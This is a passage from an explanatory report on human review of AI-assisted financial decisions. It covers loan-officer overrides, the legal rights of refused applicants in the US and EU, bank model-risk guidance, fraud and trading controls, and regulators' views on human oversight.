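| Salesperson works in a remote area that officers seldom visit | 12.6% | −0.60 |
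| Officer asks for documents that the software has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Approval comes in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

The first two rows reflect what economists call soft information, facts that are hard to put into a database. For example, one officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss on borrowers with other loans to officers' distrust of the software. A simpler explanation is that these cases are complicated and people judge them less well.

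Pressure to approve loans does measurable harm here. The company encourages this pressure by displaying each officer's number of approvals on a large screen in the meeting room. Hospitals also pressure doctors, but mostly to work faster, not to reach a particular diagnosis.

Sales pressure may also explain why software did better than people in American car lending. Chen and colleagues report that Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found automated underwriting of car loans performed better than human underwriting. The human underwriters had a reason to set prices too low, because they were bidding against other lenders for each loan, and they were worse at processing the data in complex cases. This result doesn't contradict the Chinese one, because it compares people with software, while the Chinese study measured what people add once they have seen the software's advice. Competition had a similar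 effect on Costello's suppliers, who took on worse credit risks when they used discretion on customers that rivals also wanted. In return they won more orders, a benefit that a model trained only to predict late payment would not count.

Until July 2024 the Chinese lender had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, and the number of loans they approved mattered most. The new policy gave equal weight to the number approved and the default rate on an officer's recent loans. Officers' notes about family support and business prospects then became more valuable, and the losses linked to home provinces and remote salespeople were no longer significant. However, the loss from being behind on approvals grew, and officers began to do worse when they were busy or close to a holiday. The company also separated its lending and sales departments at about that time, so the new policy may not explain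 all of these changes.

These officers had far more time than many medical reviewers. Each approved an average of 792 loans in 2024, or about three per working day. If officers do worse at busy times even with half an hour per case, a bank that gives them two minutes is likely to get what Züger and colleagues call rubber-stamping.

### Showing officers the software's reasons

Overrides are more useful when loan evaluators can see why the software made its recommendation. Tian Lu of Arizona State University tested this in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment published in *Management Science*, which varied whether evaluators who received an algorithm's recommendations could also see the main factors behind them. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate. The gains came from the few cases in which evaluators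 corrected its mistakes, and evaluators who disagreed with it too often made worse decisions.

Seeing the factors hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more likely to be right. They did best when they noticed an apparent contradiction in the algorithm's output, such as a recommendation to reject someone that listed a long record of prompt repayment among the main reasons. The evaluators rejected fewer good applicants, and risky approvals did not rise significantly.

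To count good applicants who were rejected, the researchers had to know who would have repaid. They could have used old loans with known outcomes, or lent to applicants the evaluators had rejected. It isn't clear from Lu's account which they did, and the account includes no effect sizes, so it supports the idea of selective overrides better than it supports any forecast of how much a bank would gain. In medicine, explanations have had more mixed results.

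### Investment advice from a banker and software

An adviser can affect both what the bank recommends and whether the customer follows the recommendation. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested these two effects separately at a large German savings bank. The investments were personal loans from an online platform, which suit an experiment because each one either defaults or doesn't. The researchers trained software on more than a million past loans, and it predicted default with 73% accuracy and an AUC of 0.71.

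In September 2021, 27 bankers each judged ten loans before and after seeing the software's risk rating. Their final recommendations differed from the software's in 30% of cases and were on average three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. By the override formula, about 45% of their overrides were right. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say does not compromise quality, but the experiment found no gain, and with only 27 bankers it could have missed a modest loss. The lack of gain fits the medical evidence, since the bankers saw only the same seven facts about each loan as the software.

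The second stage involved 130 customers who had come into two branches. For each of ten loans, they had 100 euros to invest or keep, and they decided once before and once after receiving advice. The researchers told customers, at random, that the advice came from software, from a banker working with software, or from a banker. The software's advice and the bankers' advice were each right for seven of the ten loans.

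Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew that a banker had worked on it with the software than when it came from software alone. On the four loans where the two sources gave identical advice, 79% of decisions matched it when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from software alone. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both, so they evidently responded to the presence of a person rather than to having two advisers. In a later online experiment, the effect seemed to come from emotional trust, and the researchers found no evidence that it came from a belief that the advice was more accurate.

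Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 45%. An increase is believable, since following advice that is usually right should raise payoffs. Its size is less certain, because the calculation uses the logarithm of each payoff, which gives a lot of weight to investments that lost nearly everything.

The extra trust would do just as much harm if the advice were bad. Following advice in 15.5 more cases out of 100 leads to about six more good decisions when the advice is right 70% of the time, and about six more bad ones when it is right 30% of the time. The researchers paid each banker ten euros for a correct recommendation, in two cases drawn at random, so the bankers earned the most by being accurate. A bank that pays advisers to sell its own funds would be using the same trust to increase sales, and the experiment gives no reason to expect its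 customers to notice.

### Which medical findings carry over

Reviewers help when they have information the system lacks, and this is the medical finding that applies most directly to banks. It held for the radiologists in Agarwal's study and the suppliers in Costello's. A bank could therefore divide its applications much as Rajpurkar and Topol would divide scans. Software alone could decide on a salaried applicant with ten years of credit history, and an officer could interview the owner of a new restaurant who keeps the accounts in a notebook.

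That dividing line will probably move. The Chinese officers had to write down what they learned in each interview, and Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the notes by topic. A lender could feed the same notes into its software. A language model might also conduct the interview, as AMIE did with patients in Boston. But loan applicants have a stronger reason to mislead the interviewer than most patients do, so good results with patients don't show that this would work for loans.

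Some of the methods for checking reviewers work less well in a bank. A bank can test officers with planted old cases only if it approved those applications, because otherwise it doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid. The test would therefore leave out most applicants of the kind the bank tends to reject. Banks also have little evidence of their own on whether officers should give an opinion before seeing the software's output, so the case for that order still comes from medicine. The Chinese officers saw the recommendation first and the German bankers answered first, but neither study compared the two orders.

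The assumption that a human reviewer protects the person affected does not carry over from medicine to lending. A doctor who overrules a system is normally trying to help the patient, but a loan officer who does so may be trying to reach a target or do a favour for someone from home. Officers can still help applicants, for example by noticing that the software has used the wrong income or mixed up two people with the same name. They will do this reliably only if the bank gives them time and counts a wrongly rejected applicant as a mistake.

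## Assigning responsibility for an AI-assisted financial decision

Loan officers seldom have to answer for a bad decision the way doctors do for a missed diagnosis. Most have no professional licence to lose, and applicants who complain or sue do so against the bank. Stockbrokers and American mortgage officers need a licence or registration, but their firms must supervise them and usually pay the customer if something goes wrong. When software helps make the decision, regulators therefore look first at the firm and then at the managers of that part of the business.

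Britain has one of the clearest systems for identifying those managers. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, every senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators can penalise a manager if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager whose software decides 300,000 loan applications a year can't read them all, so taking reasonable steps means having the system tested, setting limits on it and acting on warnings.

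A 2018 case involving ordinary software shows how this could work for AI. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not sufficiently challenged a supplier's assurances. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which 81% of firms relied on supplier assurances and contracts for their most important AI systems from outside suppliers.

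The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the same month that senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems. It is less clear what the regulator would accept as reasonable steps. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the FCA's published examples of good practice reveal little about what it expects.

### A refused loan in the United States

Suppose a woman applies online for a car loan, and the bank's software gives her 180 points when the pass mark is 205. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, determine what happens next:

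1. The bank has 30 days from receiving her complete application to tell her its decision.
2. If it refuses, it must either give her the specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.
3. The reasons must be the main ones the bank actually used. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the bank's internal standards.
4. If the bank gives no proper reasons, or she believes it discriminated against her, she can sue the bank.

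The official commentary on Regulation B suggests ways to find the main reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed:

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Payment record | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 32 | −2 |
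| Income compared with the loan | 70 | 58 | +12 |
| Total | 180 | 210 | −30 |

The bank would tell her that she is using too much of her available credit and has missed payments. These reasons are easy to get from a scorecard that adds up points. A neural network has no fixed number of points for each factor, because the effect of a high card balance may depend on income and everything else in the file. The bank has to estimate each factor's contribution, and two methods can produce different reasons, as they can for a diagnosis. Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models, so a bank that can't identify the real reasons has a legal problem.

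Better Markets (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, makes this point in a response to Democrats on a House committee. It also argues that reasons are not enough to reveal discrimination, because a model can use seemingly neutral data that stand in for race. Comparing outcomes between groups is often the only way to detect this. The woman's two reasons could be accurate even if the model wrongly refused far more people from one group than from another.

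Human review changes which reasons the bank must give. If an applicant passes the software's test but an officer then refuses her, the reasons have to be the officer's, even if the software considered the same factors. If her score is borderline and an officer reviews the case and refuses it, the reasons have to come from both the score and the officer's review. If an officer refuses somebody on a hunch, the bank therefore can't lawfully give the score as the reason. The bank can't learn from repayment whether such a refusal was right, but someone can check the stated reason.

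### A refused loan in the European Union

In the EU, the same applicant may be able to use three laws.

| Law | When it applies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | A person's intervention and the chance to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | The credit check involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review |
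| AI Act | Software assesses a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score | Duties for makers and lenders, including human oversight |

Article 22 generally forbids fully automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A bank might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever result the score indicates. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and the agency would not tell her how it had weighted her data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision.

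The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, as SCHUFA argued, the woman would have had no effective protection, because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling doesn't specify how often a lender must override the score to avoid drawing strongly on it, but a bank whose officers almost never override it would probably struggle to argue that they make the decision.

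In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract. The company has to explain, in terms she can understand, how it used her data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, a court or data protection authority decides how much she can see.

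The Consumer Credit Directive covers more cases than Article 22 because it applies even when software does only part of the credit check. Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have been able to ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell them about these rights. The directive applies to most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not to mortgages, and the procedure depends on each country's law.

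The right to respond may help more than the right to a review. Lending experiments suggest that people improve on software mainly when they have information it lacks, and an applicant can supply such information, for instance by explaining that she missed payments while in hospital. The directive sets no minimum time for the review, and the reviewer works for the lender. But if the lender reverses a refusal, it finds out whether someone its software rejected repays. Those results wouldn't give the error rate for all refusals, because applicants who ask for a review are not a random sample.

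The AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so it is subject to the same kinds of duties as medical AI. These were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt from this category.

### American guidance on bank models

The applicant's rights apply after a refusal. Bank supervisors also want the bank to find faulty models before they refuse anybody, and from 2011 American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. One of the two, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks and published the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the old and new versions:

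| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to banks with assets of | $1 billion or more | Over $30 billion |
| Independence of the people who test models | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Duties of boards and senior managers | Set out in detail | General principles |
| Analysis of overrides | Discussed in detail | No detailed discussion |

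The loss of the advice on overrides matters most for human review. SR 11-7 told banks to track how overrides turned out, and warned that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently did better than the model, often meant the model needed revising. Banks can still track these outcomes, but the guidance no longer explains how.

The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can take a series of actions by itself. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says this is because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional models that estimate the chance of default. If a bank adds a language model that interviews applicants and summarises their answers for the scoring model, the guidance presumably covers the score but not the summary, even though a mistake in the summary could cause the bank to refuse the applicant.

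Supervisors won't criticize banks just for ignoring the guidance, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The old guidance wasn't meant to be rigid either, but Orrick notes that examiners and banks had come to apply it more prescriptively. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing a framework that didn't fit language models but warns of the danger of not replacing it.

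The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide for its examiners on generative and agentic AI systems. The title is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, how freely the system acts and whether someone can explain its output. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

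Under the guide, a bank has to demonstrate human oversight. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which relies on a law firm's analysis, reports that merely clicking "approve" doesn't count as oversight, and that the reviewer needs the skills, the facts and the power to stop the system. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight worked. But these records, like a hospital's override log, can't show by themselves whether a long run of approvals reflects good software or careless review.

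The guide creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Better Markets criticized the guide later in November, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports. The group said the guide doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that the OCC had left out the basic supervisory principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks.

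The complaint about unexplained refusals is partly right. The guide doesn't weaken Regulation B, and examiners may consider explainability. But the guide doesn't help a refused applicant unless it leads examiners to test whether the bank's stated reasons are true. Better Markets wants independent audits of lending models, which would address this more directly. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of “Super Intelligence”* notes that examiners are to identify who is accountable for a system. That person could be a middle manager, so this doesn't fully answer the criticism about the board's responsibility.

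### Trading and payments

In some financial work, people could not review every decision even if the law required it. A hypothetical bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software detects 70% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest payments. It therefore flags 700 frauds and about 10,000 honest payments, so only about 6.5% of its flags are correct. At five minutes per payment, checking every payment would require more than 110,000 full-time staff. Checking only the flagged payments would take about 890 hours a day, or roughly 120 full-time staff.

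The bank therefore sets rules for what the software can do alone. The software might let small payments through, hold large ones to new recipients and ask the customer to confirm anything in between. British law lets a bank delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which leaves time for someone to phone the customer. The OCC's guide draws attention to systems that release payments held for suspected fraud, probably because a released payment may be impossible to recover.

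British refund rules also place responsibility on firms. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. The victim doesn't have to prove that either firm's software was faulty, unlike a patient who sues the maker of a diagnostic system.

Trading is faster still. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software was conventional, but the Securities and Exchange Commission's account of the failure applies just as well to AI:

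1. Knight installed new order-handling code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. On the eighth server, customers' orders switched that function on again.
3. The old function no longer recognised when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market.
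4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old function then ran on those as well.

The system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had people in a position to intervene, but they didn't know which part had failed, and their attempt to help increased the losses.

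An automatic limit on positions would have worked without anyone diagnosing the fault. Knight built up unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that rate, a system that stopped sending orders once those positions reached $100 million would have stopped within the first minute. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so at the same rate it would have lost about $7 million on $100 million.

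American rules already required brokers to have controls that blocked orders above preset limits, and the chief executive had to certify those controls every year. The SEC found that Knight's controls and its certification were inadequate, and the firm paid $12 million. European rules also require trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

Limits catch large or sudden failures but not small, steady ones. A fraud model that wrongly blocks 2% of payments from one neighbourhood may never trigger an alarm. To find such errors, the firm has to audit past decisions, including a random sample of the ones nobody questioned, and compare the results across groups of customers. It also has to record which version of the software made each decision.

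AI agents may need the same kinds of control, but few act freely yet. In the British survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that cutting an agent off from payment networks such as Visa could act as a kill switch.

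### When many firms make the same mistake

A limit at one firm doesn't protect against many firms making the same mistake at once. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are unrelated, a good applicant has a one in 1,000 chance of being refused by all three. If they all use the same model with the same data, the chance is one in ten. Among 10,000 good applicants, the number who can't borrow from any of the three rises from 10 to 1,000, even though each bank still wrongly refuses 10%.

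No bank would find the error in its own records, because none of them lent to those applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each firm alone.

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the British survey and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. These figures measure firms' dependence on outsiders but not how many firms share a supplier, so they can't be used to estimate how closely firms' errors would match.

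In markets, funds that use similar models can also make each other's losses worse. In August 2007, many hedge funds that traded shares using statistical models lost heavily within a few days, while the overall market moved much less. Khandani and Lo suggest in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned. Those funds then sold too. A rule that makes a fund sell when its losses reach a limit protects that fund but adds to the selling.

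Stopping this takes controls across the whole market. American stock exchanges already pause trading when the main share index falls by 7% in a day. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raises the possibility of similar market-wide stops for faulty AI models. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of AI agents make them herd, or all buy or sell together. Breeden said that, for now, trading firms seem to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

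### How much human review regulators want

Financial regulators disagree less than their best-known statements suggest. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. Breeden said in her speech that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated arrangements may be necessary.

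Sanjay Malhotra, governor of India's central bank, asked bankers in August for "meaningful human oversight" (*Winning in the AI Era*, Malhotra, 2026). He meant that people must be able to explain a decision, intervene and, where necessary, override it. He said that a bank can never excuse a decision by saying that the model made it.

But Malhotra asked for this oversight only where an error could cause material harm to a customer or to financial stability. Breeden was talking about agents that trade or make payments in volumes too large for a person to review each transaction. The FSB also includes human oversight among the 12 practices it proposed in June, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). Malhotra and Breeden could both accept software that blocks a suspicious card payment on its own, if the bank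 is responsible for it and the customer can reach a person able to unblock the payment.

Responsibility is harder to assign for small loans. A refusal can do great harm to someone starting a business, so Malhotra's test seems to require a person who can overrule the software. But he also hopes that AI will let banks lend to people with no formal accounts at a fraction of today's cost per loan, which leaves little money for interviews. Suppose an interview costs a bank 10, a quarter of what it earns on a typical small loan. Interviewing all 1,000 applicants would cost 10,000. If the software refuses 400 of them and 40 ask for a review, as the new European right allows, the interviews would cost only 400. The other 360 would get no human review, and they may include the people least used to dealing with banks, whose circumstances are least likely to appear in the software's data.
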